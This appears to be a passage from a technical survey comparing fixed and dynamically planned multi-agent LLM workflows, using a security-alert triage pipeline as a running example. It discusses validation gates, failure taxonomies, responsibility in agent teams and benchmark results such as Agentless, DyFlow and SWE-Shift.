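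These inputs are illustrative, and real pipelines will break some of the assumptions. Stages often fail on the same alerts, because a confusing alert can confuse all of them. This overlap raises the overall success rate. Without gates, five stages that each succeed 95% of the time could have an overall success rate between 75%, if their failures never coincide, and 95%, if they always do.

The assumption about retries is probably too optimistic. If the retry repeats a caught mistake half the time, the 94% falls to about 86%. If it always does, the gate helps only if it can also stop the run or warn someone. Repeated mistakes could be common, since Wang and colleagues judged that in 56 of their 95 runs the error was in a plan or policy, so restoring the agent's earlier state would have repeated it.

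The formula also assumes no false alarms. If each gate rejects 10% of correct work and the pipeline accepts the retry unchecked, overall success falls only to about 92%, but the share of stages that have to run again rises from 4% to 13.5%. The damage is greater if a gate rejects the same good work every time, for example because an agent keeps omitting a required line.

In theory, one gate at the end works nearly as well as five. If it caught 80% of bad results and the whole pipeline ran again after each rejection, the pipeline would succeed about 91% of the time. However, that gate would have to recognise errors from every stage, including errors whose evidence was lost before the final output.

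### What four kinds of gate can detect

A designer can use code, a model or a person as a gate, and each detects different things in the alert pipeline:

| Gate | Can detect | Can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Format check | A missing field or a malformed version number | A complete, well-formed note that is false |
| Executable test | A record outside the half hour, or an affected plugin version | Any error for which nobody wrote a test |
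| Second model | A conclusion that the evidence doesn't support | Facts absent from its input, and many errors it shares with the first model |
| Human | Anything they have the time, access and reason to investigate | An omission that nothing prompts them to look into |

Format checks take little compute and can catch many failures when the model is weak. *MASLab* (2025) found that format errors caused 53% of failures on one set of exam questions and 57% on maths problems when AgentVerse, a multi-agent system, ran on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. However, *MASLab*�chose this case because its results were unusual. A correct format is also little evidence that the content is right. When Zhou and colleagues removed part of a message's content, 76.2% of the resulting failures gave no immediate signal, compared with 20.7% of failures overall.

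Executable tests can check content if the designer can state the rule. Huang and colleagues found that syntax errors had little effect on a linear system that ran its code through an outside compiler. Semantic errors did more damage on average because the faulty code looked normal. The alert pipeline could use ordinary code to check that 4.3 is outside the affected range. A better test would query web-03 for the plugin version. Wang and colleagues list rechecking beliefs against the environment among the controls that would have addressed most of the errors they studied.

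A second model needs no exact rule and can read free text, but accompanying text can mislead it. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a system noticed an error in a program when the code had no comments, but accepted the faulty code when someone added a comment saying the bug had been corrected. Adding the comment misled all six systems. It had the same effect as a false "pass", so it is probably better to give a checker the evidence without the previous agent's verdict.

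Anchan and Sen suggest that a checker with a fresh context may share fewer errors than a model rechecking its own work in the same conversation. They call this plausible but not established. A test would need to use the same checking prompt for both.

Model checks worked well in the faulty-agent experiment. Huang and colleagues tested two on a programming team with a linear structure. The Challenger told every agent to question the work it received, and the Inspector was an extra agent that read and corrected every message. The team solved 76.2% of problems normally and 43.3% with a faulty coder. With the faulty coder, the Challenger raised the score to 70.7%, the Inspector to 74.4%, and both together to 75.0%. When no agent was faulty, the Challenger lowered the score slightly, to 74.6%, which may be due to false alarms or chance. These gains may not carry over to ordinary mistakes, because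 the experimenters inserted errors into one agent and left the checkers working normally.

A human can check information outside the pipeline, for example by logging in to web-03 or phoning its administrator. But the summary in the login example gives the analyst no reason to do so, and checking thousands of alerts this way would defeat the purpose of the pipeline. It makes sense to send people the cases that other gates can't settle, plus a random sample of those that passed, as in the insurance workflow studied by Pan and colleagues. Without the sample, the team would not learn about errors that every gate misses.

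Two checks help most when they miss different errors. If an executable test and a model check each catch 80% of failures independently, together they catch 96%. Running the same model check a second time with the same prompt and evidence would probably add much less.

### The MAST failure taxonomy

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) gives designers some idea of which failures to expect. Researchers at Berkeley developed it by reading about 150 traces from several multi-agent frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, and sorting the problems into 14 failure modes. Three annotators labelled samples independently and revised the definitions until they largely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. After comparing a language model's labels with the human ones, the team could use the model to label more traces.

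The failure modes fall into three categories:

- System design accounts for a little over 40% of the labelled failures. Examples are an agent that ignores its role, repeats finished work or doesn't know when to stop.
- Misalignment between agents accounts for about a third. An agent may withhold information, ignore what another agent sent, or drift away from the task.
- Verification accounts for a little over a fifth. The run ends too early, or the check is missing, incomplete or wrong.

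Checks matter more than the last share suggests, because a good gate could also catch many failures from the other two categories. In the login example, the time-zone mistake occurred in the query stage, but a better validation stage would have prevented the wrong summary.

The developers also tried to repair ChatDev. In a test of only about 30 tasks, clearer roles, including a rule about which agent could end a discussion, raised the share of correct programs from 25% to 34%. Changing the one-way sequence into a loop, which ended when a reviewing agent approved the work or the rounds ran out, raised it to 41%. Both versions are still static workflows, so these gains did not require giving up a fixed structure. But most programs still failed, and the developers concluded that many failures need more complex solutions.

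Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) have since worked with IBM Research to apply MAST to agents that handle IT incidents, a task close to alert triage. The benchmark they used normally gives a single number, such as a success rate, and MAST adds a record of how each run failed. A security team could label its own failed alerts the same way before deciding where to put a gate.

### When checking is nobody's job

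Some failures happen because no agent looks at the whole result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same Claude model. In each team, a project manager divided a programming task among eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. The researchers chose data that made it impossible to do both.

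The teams' programs caught fewer cases, and using a stronger model doesn't reliably solve the problem. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less with the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 with the other models.

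Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have long studied in human groups. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, so they found fewer problems, and they were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher on average. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and attempted a fix, the difference fell to 3.9 points.

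That analysis suggests a cause but doesn't prove it, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them. The behaviours explained only 16% of the gap on the news task, and that result wasn't statistically significant. The scores also measure how a team balanced two incompatible goals. A program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score but ignore the budget.

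Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised the safety of the whole system. Neither did telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety, or telling coders to report concerns to the manager. By contrast, *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* cites a medical system in which structured peer review cut ethical violations by 89%.

Naming one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any file, raised the sepsis score by an average of 26.4 points. Adding a document that set out the safety requirements increased the gain to 31.8 points. On the news task, the lead alone added only 1.5 points, and the lead and document together added 8.5. Using both was the most reliable approach, but the lead's effect depends on the task and the model.

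The teams weren't static pipelines, since the manager chose the subtasks in each run, but the problem could well be worse in a pipeline with predefined roles. An agent told to check records against an alert has little reason to ask whether the server is safe. Srinivasan and colleagues note that staying within an assigned task can be sensible, because agents that exceed their instructions can also cause harm. The designer has to assign responsibility for the overall result.

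In the alert pipeline, one agent could decide whether the evidence supports closing the alert. It would need the original searches, permission to run its own, and authority to send the case back or pass it to a human. In the login example, a wider search would have found the login recorded at 13:04.

This agent would itself be a serious point of failure. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports that in one team, an error inserted at the supervisor spread through the whole system in every case, compared with 9.7% of cases when the error started at an ordinary worker. It would therefore be safer to let the agent return work but not rewrite it, and to have analysts check a random sample of the alerts it closes.

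## When the assumptions behind a pipeline fail

The gates in the alert pipeline check each stage's work against what the designer expected, so they are much less useful when the designer's expectation is wrong.

### What a fixed order assumes

The alert pipeline's four searches suit an attack on a web server, which is the kind of alert its designer had in mind. Suppose the next alert is about an employee's mailbox that has started forwarding all its mail to an outside address. There is no server, plugin or web request to look up, and none of the searches can read the forwarding rule. The query agent will probably search for whatever comes closest, such as the employee's recent logins. The validation agent may well pass those records, since they concern the right person and the right half hour.

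The pipeline also depends on its tools behaving as they did when the designer tested them. If the database team renames the `status` column, the first search fails with an error, which code can catch. Moving the web-03 logs to a new table and leaving the old one in place is worse, because the search then runs normally and returns nothing. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), a study of code repairs after changes to software interfaces, cites an experiment in which Kraishan introduced faults into agents' tools. The agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

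Even correct evidence can go out of date during a run. Suppose the searches run at 14:08 and find version 4.3 of the plugin on web-03. At 14:09, while the validation agent is reading the records, an administrator restores web-03 from a backup that contains version 4.1. The summary that reaches the analyst at 14:10 still lists version 4.3.

Each stage also assumes that the earlier ones have supplied everything it needs. Suppose logins from the outside address fail on web-03 but one succeeds on web-04, which the alert doesn't mention. The query agent searches only web-03, as its instructions require. The validation agent checks that every record concerns the right server, so it would reject the login to web-04 even if a search returned it.

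Finally, every template contains guesses about what a model can do. A designer might overestimate the model and ask it to judge encoded requests that it can't decode. Another might allow only four simple searches because they underestimate the model, and keep that limit long after newer models could have investigated properly. Underestimates are easy to overlook because nothing visibly breaks, unlike when an upgraded model suddenly stops producing a plain "pass".

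### Li and Zhu's argument about self-correction

Li and Zhu conclude that a static workflow can't correct itself when "upstream assumptions are violated or downstream conditions change". Their argument amounts to this:

1. The structure of a static workflow can't change in response to what happens during a run.
2. Some situations require a workflow to skip a stage, revisit an earlier decision, add a subtask or give an agent more authority.
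3. In those situations, therefore, only a human can correct the workflow.

The first premise is true by definition if "structure" means the template, but false if it means what Yue and colleagues call the realized graph, which can differ from run to run. The second premise is true. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the designer may already have written the required skip, return or extra stage into the template. The argument also needs the premise that the template has no route that fits the situation and no stage with enough freedom to deal with it.

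Whether a static workflow can cope when an assumption fails depends on its template. A pre-written branch could send mailbox alerts to a stage that reads mail settings, and a loop could repeat a search that returns nothing.

A stage can also adapt internally while the overall structure stays fixed. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), a study of programs that repair software, calls this "scaffolded execution". If the validation stage of the alert pipeline were an agent that could search any server's logs, it might find the login to web-04 by itself.

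Escalation fits Li and Zhu's conclusion better, since a human corrects the course. Still, a pipeline that detects an unfamiliar alert and passes it to an analyst is useful, and much safer than one that writes a confident summary of the wrong evidence. Redesigning the pipeline between runs comes too late for the current alert but can help with thousands of later ones. If the logs moved to a new table on Monday, one edit to the template could fix the problem for Tuesday's alerts. A person usually makes that edit, although software can also rewrite workflows.

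The same remedies cover all five broken assumptions:

| What went wrong | What a static template could include | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The alert was about a mailbox | A branch with searches of mail settings | The next kind of alert that nobody expected |
| The logs moved to a new table | A test search that must return known, recent rows | A fault that the test search doesn't touch |
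| The server changed during the run | A second reading of the plugin version just before the summary | A change after the second reading |
| The attack succeeded on web-04 | A search for the outside address on every server | Evidence that none of the tools can reach |
| The designer misjudged the model | Tests on old alerts with looser and tighter limits | Abilities that the old alerts don't test |

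The failures in this table therefore come from an incomplete template. A designer who had anticipated them could have handled each one without making the workflow dynamic. The fixed design itself causes a narrower problem, because the pipeline can't create a new stage during a run when something unanticipated happens. Anticipating everything can also become impractical, since just ten optional stages allow 1,024 routes.

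Some failures would remain even if the workflow were dynamic. An agent in Li and Zhu's closed-loop workflow still couldn't read the forwarding rule without access to the mail system. It would also have to notice that something was wrong, and the old log table would look as empty to it as to an agent in a static workflow.

### How many unexpected cases it takes

Suppose a pipeline handles 95% of expected alerts correctly but only 10% of unexpected ones, while a flexible agent handles 85% of both correctly. These numbers are invented, but they show what the choice depends on. If *u* is the share of alerts that are unexpected, the pipeline's success rate is

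0.95(1 − *u*) + 0.10*u* = 0.95 − 0.85*u*

This equals the agent's 0.85 when *u* is 0.10/0.85, or about 11.8%. The agent does better when unexpected cases are more common than that.

Now suppose the pipeline recognises a share *d* of the unexpected cases and passes them to an analyst, who gets 95% of them right. The break-even point becomes 0.118/(1 − *d*):

| Unexpected cases that the pipeline detects | Share of unexpected cases above which the agent wins |
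|---|---|
| None | 11.8% |
| 50% | 23.5% |
| 80% | 58.8% |
| 90% | The pipeline wins at any share |

Detecting half of the unexpected cases doubles the threshold. Detecting them can be easier than handling them, because the pipeline only has to detect that an alert doesn't fit. But false alarms take up analysts' time. If 5% of 10,000 daily alerts are unexpected and the detector catches 80% of them, it correctly escalates 400. If it also flags 5% of the ordinary alerts, analysts receive another 475, so more than half of the escalated alerts are false alarms.

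The comparison is also a little unfair to the agent, which could escalate cases too. If it flagged half of its mistakes and the analyst again got 95% of those right, its success rate would rise to about 92%. It would then outperform a pipeline that detects 80% of unexpected cases if more than 17% of all cases were unexpected, down from 59%.

The share of cases that a real design fails to cover is hard to know. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five leading open-source agent designs on 300 software problems, all using GPT-4o. The best design solved 147 problems, while the five together solved 184. On that attempt, the best design missed 37 problems that the same model solved with another design. Some of the difference is probably luck, because five runs of the best design would together also have solved more than 147.

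Unexpected cases may also arrive all at once. If a change to the logs affects every alert for 11 days, about 3% of the year's alerts are unexpected. The pipeline still averages 92.5% accuracy over the year, well above the agent, but it gets nine in ten alerts wrong on those 11 days. If the team noticed immediately and switched to the agent while repairing the pipeline, the yearly average would be 94.7%. How quickly somebody notices a change therefore matters more than the annual share of unexpected cases.

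### Changes during a run

The calculation assumes that a flexible agent copes with surprises as well as it does with routine work. Recent results suggest that agents cope much worse with surprises. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 17 programming agents on changes that happen while they are working. Each agent began a real software task. After a set number of actions, the researchers saved the state of the run and continued it twice, once undisturbed and once with a change, such as a colleague's edit, a new requirement or a different tool interface. They wrote 120 scenarios covering 12 kinds of change and introduced each change at nine points. They also checked that an agent would fail if it ignored the change and that a correct recovery was possible.

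Every agent did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.4% of undisturbed continuations but only 24.8% of changed ones, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 62.0% to 18.3%. In the cases where GPT-6 Astra succeeded without a change, it also succeeded with one less than a third of the time.

The results depended heavily on what changed. Huang and colleagues report a paired score, which mainly counts runs where the agent succeeds both with and without the change. When a user edited the code, the best agent scored 63.5%. All 17 agents scored zero when a tool or its access rules changed, like the moved logs in the alert example. They also scored zero when their evidence described an earlier state of the system, as with the restored server.

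Those zeros may make the agents look worse than they are, because one missed check counts as failure and some scenarios gave agents no command for running tests. One agent's code passed the original tests, but the attempt still failed, partly because the agent hadn't rechecked the current information after its last edit. Other failures were more serious. One agent removed a function that a colleague had just added, and all 39 original tests still passed.

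The researchers then gave five of the agents more help by announcing the change, supplying a fresh reading of the system's state and removing the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised the paired score by 6 to 9 points, but it still reached only 11% to 18%. For four of the five agents, removing the old conversation brought the largest gain. Increasing an agent's budget from four million to 16 million tokens added less than 0.3 points.

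A static pipeline could provide the same help by adding a step before the summary that checks for changes. This step would repeat the searches and give the new results to an agent that hasn't seen the old ones. That might work quite well, but the benchmark didn't include a static pipeline, so it doesn't show whether one would beat the flexible agents.

It is hard to find an experiment that changes something during a run and compares a fixed pipeline with a flexible agent on the same tasks. *ControlScope* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close. In it, a model wrote a program for each task, and the study compared three rules for what a reviewing model could do while the program ran. Under the strictest rule, the program simply continued. A looser rule let the reviewer change the data in the next tool call, and the loosest also let it replace the rest of the program.

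| Tasks | Program continues | Reviewer may replace the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 20 file tasks, reviewer reasons at length | 13 | 15 to 16 |
| 20 file tasks, reviewer answers quickly | 13 | 10 to 13 |
| 87 simulated household tasks | 85 | 87 |
| 134 other household tasks | 134 | 127 |
| 585 tasks in simulated apps | 414 | 416 |

Allowing rewrites made little overall difference, and the result for the app tasks is slightly inflated because a replacement program got a new allowance of tool calls. On the 87 household tasks, rewriting produced two extra successes but took about 30 times as many output tokens with a reviewer that reasoned at length.

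Individual runs show why the results are mixed. One program read student records one at a time and used up its 100 tool calls before finishing. A replacement that read them in batches finished within 18 calls. But in a file-sorting task, the reviewer kept replacing its own repairs. Ning and colleagues later ran each of the 71 replacements from one failed run without further interruption, and 49 reached the goal. They also tested a rule that stopped the reviewer after one repair. Across 23 runs, the rule lost three successes and gained none.

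These results show that the usefulness of allowing changes to a workflow depends on the judgement of whatever makes them. They don't directly test Li and Zhu's claim, because the researchers introduced no outside change, a model wrote the programs, and even under the strictest rule the agent could plan again when a program ended.

*Spec-Driven Hardware Evolution via Executable Contract Refinement and Proof-Guided RTL Update* (2026) compares a fixed graph of agents with a more flexible arrangement for updating chip designs. The fixed graph used fewer tokens and less time but needed more rounds of repair. These results are consistent with a fixed order being efficient when work follows the usual path, but the comparison reports only a single run.

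### Agentless and the improvement of models

Better models can also undermine the assumptions behind a pipeline, usually more slowly than a broken tool does. The best-known example comes from software repair. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether the job needed autonomous agents at all, and built a pipeline with three fixed phases:

1. Localisation narrows the search from files to classes and functions, and then to the places that need editing.
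2. Repair generates 40 candidate patches.
3. Validation runs the project's existing tests and a new test that tries to reproduce the bug, and then picks the most common of the remaining patches.

In Agentless, the model did the work within each phase but never chose the next step. With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 96 of the 300 problems (32%) in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports, at an average cost of $0.70 per problem. SWE-agent, in which the model chooses each command, solved 55 with the same model at $2.53 per problem. Agentless beat all the open-source agents in the comparison, but eight closed-source systems scored higher, the best at 43%. OpenAI then used Agentless to report coding results for its GPT-4o and o1 models.

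Xia and colleagues distrusted agents and used a fixed order of steps instead, which was a sensible response to the weaknesses of the models of the time. Those models misused tools, lost their way over 30 or 40 turns and rarely filtered out misleading information. Too much text also confused them. When the localisation phase showed the model an outline of each file instead of the full text, the correct location stayed in the selection for 58.3% of problems instead of 53.7%, and the step cost $0.02 instead of $0.15.

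*PatchPilot* (2025) points out that Agentless can't refine its diagnosis or its candidate patches if those patches fail validation. A designer could add a loop for this while keeping the order of the stages fixed. The tests Agentless generated were also fairly weak. Of the 213 that reproduced a bug, only 94 passed once the correct fix was applied.

The pipelines' lead over agents didn't last. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems. With GPT-4o, Agentless scored 38.8% and SWE-agent 23.2%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a version of SWE-agent with extra tools scored 49.0%, close to the 50.8% that *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists for an Agentless-style pipeline using the same model. With Claude Opus 4, the agent version scored 73.2%.

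Yang and colleagues trained a model specifically for the fixed approach and reached 60.4%, the best result for a pipeline of this kind at the time. But this required 40 patches and 40 tests per problem, and with one of each, the pipeline scored 48.0%. After some extra training as an agent, the same model scored 48.6% on its first attempt. The pipeline's apparent advantage here seems to have come from making more attempts.

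Yang and colleagues argue that the fixed steps are most useful as preparation for agents, because a model can practise finding bugs, editing code and checking its work separately. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) similarly describes using a simplified version of Agentless to train and test a model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that such training also improved the model's results as an agent. The developers then trained it in an agent loop of up to 200 turns.

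Today's agents have largely overcome the weaknesses that Agentless was designed around, at least for this kind of task. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of 642 problems harder than those in the older benchmark. Kimi K3 solved 97.5% with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that gives the model little more than a command line. These results show that a model no longer needs a fixed pipeline to repair most software bugs. All 11 systems in the comparison were agents, so it doesn't show how well a fixed pipeline would now do. A version of Agentless with one of these models might also score very well.

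Other kinds of structure around a model have also become less important for software repair. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a programming agent with more built-in tools. OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 points with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. *SWE-Serve* (2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent scored 75.5% with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on tasks about the software that runs AI models. The model developers' own agents scored lower, with Codex at 73.6% and Claude Code at 69.8%.

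The trend isn't universal. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) finds that one agent program trailed the best by 10.3 points with one model and by 2.1 with another. When Hu and colleagues asked models to write whole programs from scratch, the strongest models gained the most from a fuller agent. Adding helpers for specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 5.9 points, while general helpers for design, coding and testing lowered scores. Structure that adds a useful check may stay valuable as models improve, even if structure that makes up for a model's weakness probably won't.

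A better model can also improve a pipeline, because it does the work inside each stage. In the earlier calculation, suppose a new model raises the agent's success rate from 85% to 93% and the pipeline's rate on expected alerts from 95% to 98%, while the pipeline still handles only 10% of unexpected ones. The agent now does better overall once unexpected cases exceed 5.7% of alerts, down from 11.8%. A security team that changes models should therefore test a flexible agent alongside its existing pipeline. If it tests only the pipeline, it may see a higher score and not discover that the fixed order has become the main limitation.

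## Workflows whose structure is decided at run time

The four-stage pipeline could not handle the alert about a mailbox that forwards mail to an outside address. If the company adds a tool that can read mail settings, a designer could let the system decide part of the workflow's structure after it has seen the alert, instead of writing another branch for such alerts. Yue and colleagues sort methods for doing this into selection, generation and editing.

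### Selecting, generating and editing

In selection, the designer builds one large graph with more stages than any single alert needs, and a controller switches on the relevant ones. A security team could include stages for web logs, logins, mail settings and malware. For the mailbox alert, the controller would switch on only logins and mail settings. Adaptive Graph Pruning, for example, learns which agents and connections to switch off for a given task. Selection is fairly safe because it uses only parts of a graph the designer already wrote. According to Yue and colleagues, it also often captures a large share of the savings of more ambitious methods. But the controller can't add a stage the designer left out, such as one for mail settings.

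In generation, a model writes a new graph for the alert before any stage runs. For the mailbox, it might plan to read the forwarding rule, list recent logins to the account, find out which messages left the company, search other mailboxes for the same rule, and write a summary. Assemble Your Crew builds such a graph by adding roles and their connections one after another. FlowReasoner uses a model trained by reinforcement learning to assemble a workflow for each request from a library of operations. The plan can combine steps in a way no designer anticipated, but it is based only on the text of the alert.

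Editing the plan during a run helps when the evidence changes what needs to be investigated. Suppose the mail log shows that someone created the rule from an address that had been used to log in to web-04 an hour earlier. The generated plan has no stage for web-04, so it would report only on the mailbox. An editing system could add a stage that examines web-04 before the summary. In AgentConductor, a model writes a whole graph and the program runs it. If the result fails, the model writes another graph, until one succeeds or the budget runs out. AOrchestra instead lets its main agent create a new agent as an ordinary action, much like calling a tool.

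### DyFlow step by step

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DyFlow*, split the work of editing between two models. A designer plans a few operations at a time, and an executor carries them out. One round goes like this:

1. GPT-4o mini summarises the state of the run, including the task, the earlier plans, the results so far and any errors.
2. The designer reads the summary, chooses a subgoal and writes a small graph of operations. It picks from 11 templates, such as "decompose problem", "generate answer", "review solution" and "terminate". For each operation it writes an instruction and lists the earlier results the executor should receive.
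3. The executor runs the operations in order and stores each result in a shared memory.
4. The program updates the state and calls the designer again, which can continue, go back, revise the plan or stop. The run also ends after a maximum number of rounds.

The small graphs contain no branches or loops. DyFlow gets the same effect by having the designer plan again once it has the results.

One test problem gives a triangle with AB = 10, AC longer than 10 and sin B = 3/5, and asks for the difference between the two possible lengths of BC. The cosine of B can be 4/5 or −4/5. Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion parameters, used only the positive value when it answered in one go, and got 6. With Phi-4 as the executor, DyFlow identified both values in the first round, calculated and reviewed both lengths in the second, refined the answer in the third and wrote up the correct answer, 16, in the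 last. The example illustrates the process well, but it is weak evidence that revising a plan helps, because DyFlow found the negative value in the first round, before it had any feedback to respond to.

The designer is also a version of Phi-4, trained on about 1,500 successful plans and then on 2,000 that the researchers had labelled good or bad. The training covered the medical, maths and logic benchmarks below, but not the other two. Every method in the table used Phi-4 to do the work:

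| Benchmark | Single answer | Best rival | DyFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialMaze (social deduction) | 6.5% | 13.4% (MaAS) | 17.2% |
| PubMedQA (medical questions) | 67.3% | 69.7% (AFlow) | 72.9% |
| MATH | 66.8% | 74.0% (AFlow) | 76.4% |
| LiveBench (logic) | 40.0% | 44.0% (MaAS) | 48.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.6% | 89.0% (AFlow) | 92.1% |

DyFlow averaged 61.45%, compared with 57.50% for AFlow, whose workflows stay the same once in use, and 57.74% for MaAS, which generates a workflow for each question. Generating a workflow for each question therefore gained almost nothing over a good static workflow here, while editing the workflow gained about four points. The test sets are small, though, and DyFlow led the best other method by only five to ten questions on each.

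Wang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. The average fell most, to 56.48%, when the designer had to plan the whole problem at once without feedback, which put it slightly below AFlow. Fixing the choice of operations lowered it to 56.97%, and leaving out either stage of the designer's training lowered it to 57.45% or 59.00%. Feedback seems to matter, but the designer was trained to plan one round at a time, so planning everything at once was also a task it wasn't trained for. It also left less room to use extra computation on a hard problem.

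Running the MATH test cost $0.30 with DyFlow, $0.21 with AFlow and $0.10 with MaAS. DyFlow's benefit also depended on the executor. With GPT-4.1 mini, DyFlow scored 42.8% on SocialMaze, compared with 21.0% for a single step-by-step answer. With GPT-4o mini, it raised the SocialMaze score only from 3.1% to 3.8% and made no difference on LiveBench.

#### What the "never worse" theorem proves

Wang and colleagues prove that DyFlow is "never worse than static". Let *J*(π) be the expected score of a planning rule π. A designer could always ignore the state and return the same plan, so every static rule is also a rule that DyFlow could follow. The best rule in a larger set is at least as good as the best in a smaller one:

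max *J*(π) over DyFlow's rules ≥ max *J*(π) over static rules

This is true of the best possible rules, but a designer that has learned a mediocre rule can easily do worse than a well-tested template.

Their second result is more useful in practice. If the designer's choice in round *t* falls short of the best available choice by at most εₜ, the whole run falls short by at most

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T

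Each round of planning can fix a problem, but it can also introduce a new mistake, as in the file-sorting run where a reviewer kept replacing its own repairs.

### Flow and a test with inserted faults

In *Flow*, Niu, Song and colleagues (2025) deliberately broke some of their own runs, which makes their experiment more relevant to Li and Zhu's claim. In their system, a model drafts several graphs of subtasks, and code picks the one with the highest average number of subtasks per step. Four subtasks in a single chain take four steps and score 1. If two of them can run at the same time, the four take three steps and score 4/3. If graphs tie, the code picks the one whose connections are spread most evenly. After each batch of subtasks, a model reads the results and can add, delete, rewrite, rerun or reassign subtasks.

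This scoring rule favours speed and doesn't measure whether a plan is sound. For the web-03 alert, a plan that scheduled the summary alongside evidence validation would score higher than one that scheduled it afterwards. Niu and colleagues accept that correctness is hard to judge before a run and rely on later updates to fix problems.

They tested Flow on three tasks: a conference website, a board game and a set of lecture slides. Flow ran each task five times with GPT-4o mini, and each run had to pass three checks. It passed 93% of the checks overall, ahead of MetaGPT (71%) and two other multi-agent frameworks, AutoGen (67%) and CAMEL (49%). The researchers then replaced the output of some subtasks with the word "none" before the next agent received it. The times in this table come from ordinary runs:

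| Task | Checks passed after faults, no updates | Checks passed after faults, with updates | Time, no updates | Time, with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 46% | 87% | 52 s | 52 s |
| Game | 0% | 93% | 60 s | 72 s |
| Slides | 67% | 93% | 53 s | 83 s |

The effect is large, even with only 15 checks per task. However, the version without updates carried on with the missing output, which few designers would allow. A static pipeline with the rule "if a stage returns nothing, run it again" would probably recover most of the loss. The word "none" is also much easier to notice than a plausible wrong answer, such as an inventory entry that lists version 4.3.

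Flow also changed much of its plans when nothing had been broken. In ordinary runs, it altered 35% to 53% of the original subtasks with GPT-4o mini and 44% to 71% with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Either the first plans were often poor or the updating model made many unnecessary edits.

### Adaptive task graphs and their cost

DyFlow and Flow use extra tokens or time to gain flexibility, but a flexible team can also save both. Mieczkowski and colleagues found this with LATTE, the team with a revisable task list that beat MetaGPT. A lead agent drafts a graph of subtasks, and four workers carry them out. A worker can add a subtask it discovers, or claim one whose prerequisites are complete. Only the lead can reassign stalled work, force a subtask closed or order a check. Code applies these changes one at a time, so two agents can't claim the same subtask.

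The researchers compared this with a version whose graph stayed frozen after the lead had drafted it. Token counts are for successful runs:

| Task | Accuracy, frozen | Accuracy, revisable | Tokens, frozen | Tokens, revisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing a dataset | 88% | 96% | 403,000 | 122,000 |
| Debugging a program | 44% | 100% | 286,000 | 227,000 |
| Extending a library | 40% | 40% | 140,000 | 98,000 |

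The revisable version took 3.5 minutes on average across the tasks, and the frozen one took 6.0. This was partly because slow agents held up the frozen team, whose subtasks averaged 76 seconds, compared with 39 for the revisable team. The lead took work away from a stalled agent in 36% of runs.

Debugging shows the advantage of revision most clearly, since agents can't list all the faults before they have run the tests. But the lead wrote a new frozen graph at the start of every run, so the graph was not a static template in Yue and colleagues' sense. The experiment therefore compares editing a graph during the run with generating it once at the start. A template that a designer had tested on hundreds of similar tasks might do much better than a plan that a model wrote once and could not correct. The experiment also has no single-agent baseline, and Mieczkowski and colleagues note that the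 overhead of planning may outweigh the benefit on short tasks that one agent could handle.

A smaller change is to choose only the model for each step during the run. In *PROGROUTER* (Li, Abdelmoniem and Wang, 2026), a coordinator picks the next role and a router picks the model to fill it. The router estimates how complete the task is, *g*, and how much progress each model would add, *y*. It scores each model in proportion to (1 − *g*)*y*, then subtracts penalties for time and energy. A strong model is therefore worth more early on or when the work is stuck.

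On 200 programming tasks from MBPP, ProgRouter solved 79.4% using an average of 3,376 joules per task. The best alternative within the 4,500-joule budget solved 78.5% using 3,857 joules. Using Qwen 3.5 35B for every step solved 93.9% but took 4,804 joules, so a team that could exceed the budget by 7% would solve far more tasks with that model alone and no router. The gap was smaller on HumanEval Plus, where the router solved 93.0% and the same large model solved 97.1%, again slightly over budget. The alert pipeline could use this kind of router without changing any of its stages.

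### Whether these experiments test change

Most of these results are higher scores on tasks that stay the same throughout. DyFlow has no outside tools, so it can't encounter a renamed database column or a server that changes during the run, and its feedback comes from the models' own work. ProgRouter's benchmarks are also fixed. LATTE's debugging task is closer to an investigation, because agents learn what is wrong as they go, but nobody else edits the program while they work. Only Flow's test inserts a fault from outside, and that fault is easy to detect.

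The experiments therefore support the narrower claim that replanning can help a system correct its own mistakes and find subtasks it couldn't have listed at the start. Coping with a change in the environment is a different skill, and in the SWE-Shift tests, agents that were free to choose every step still failed most tasks after such a change.

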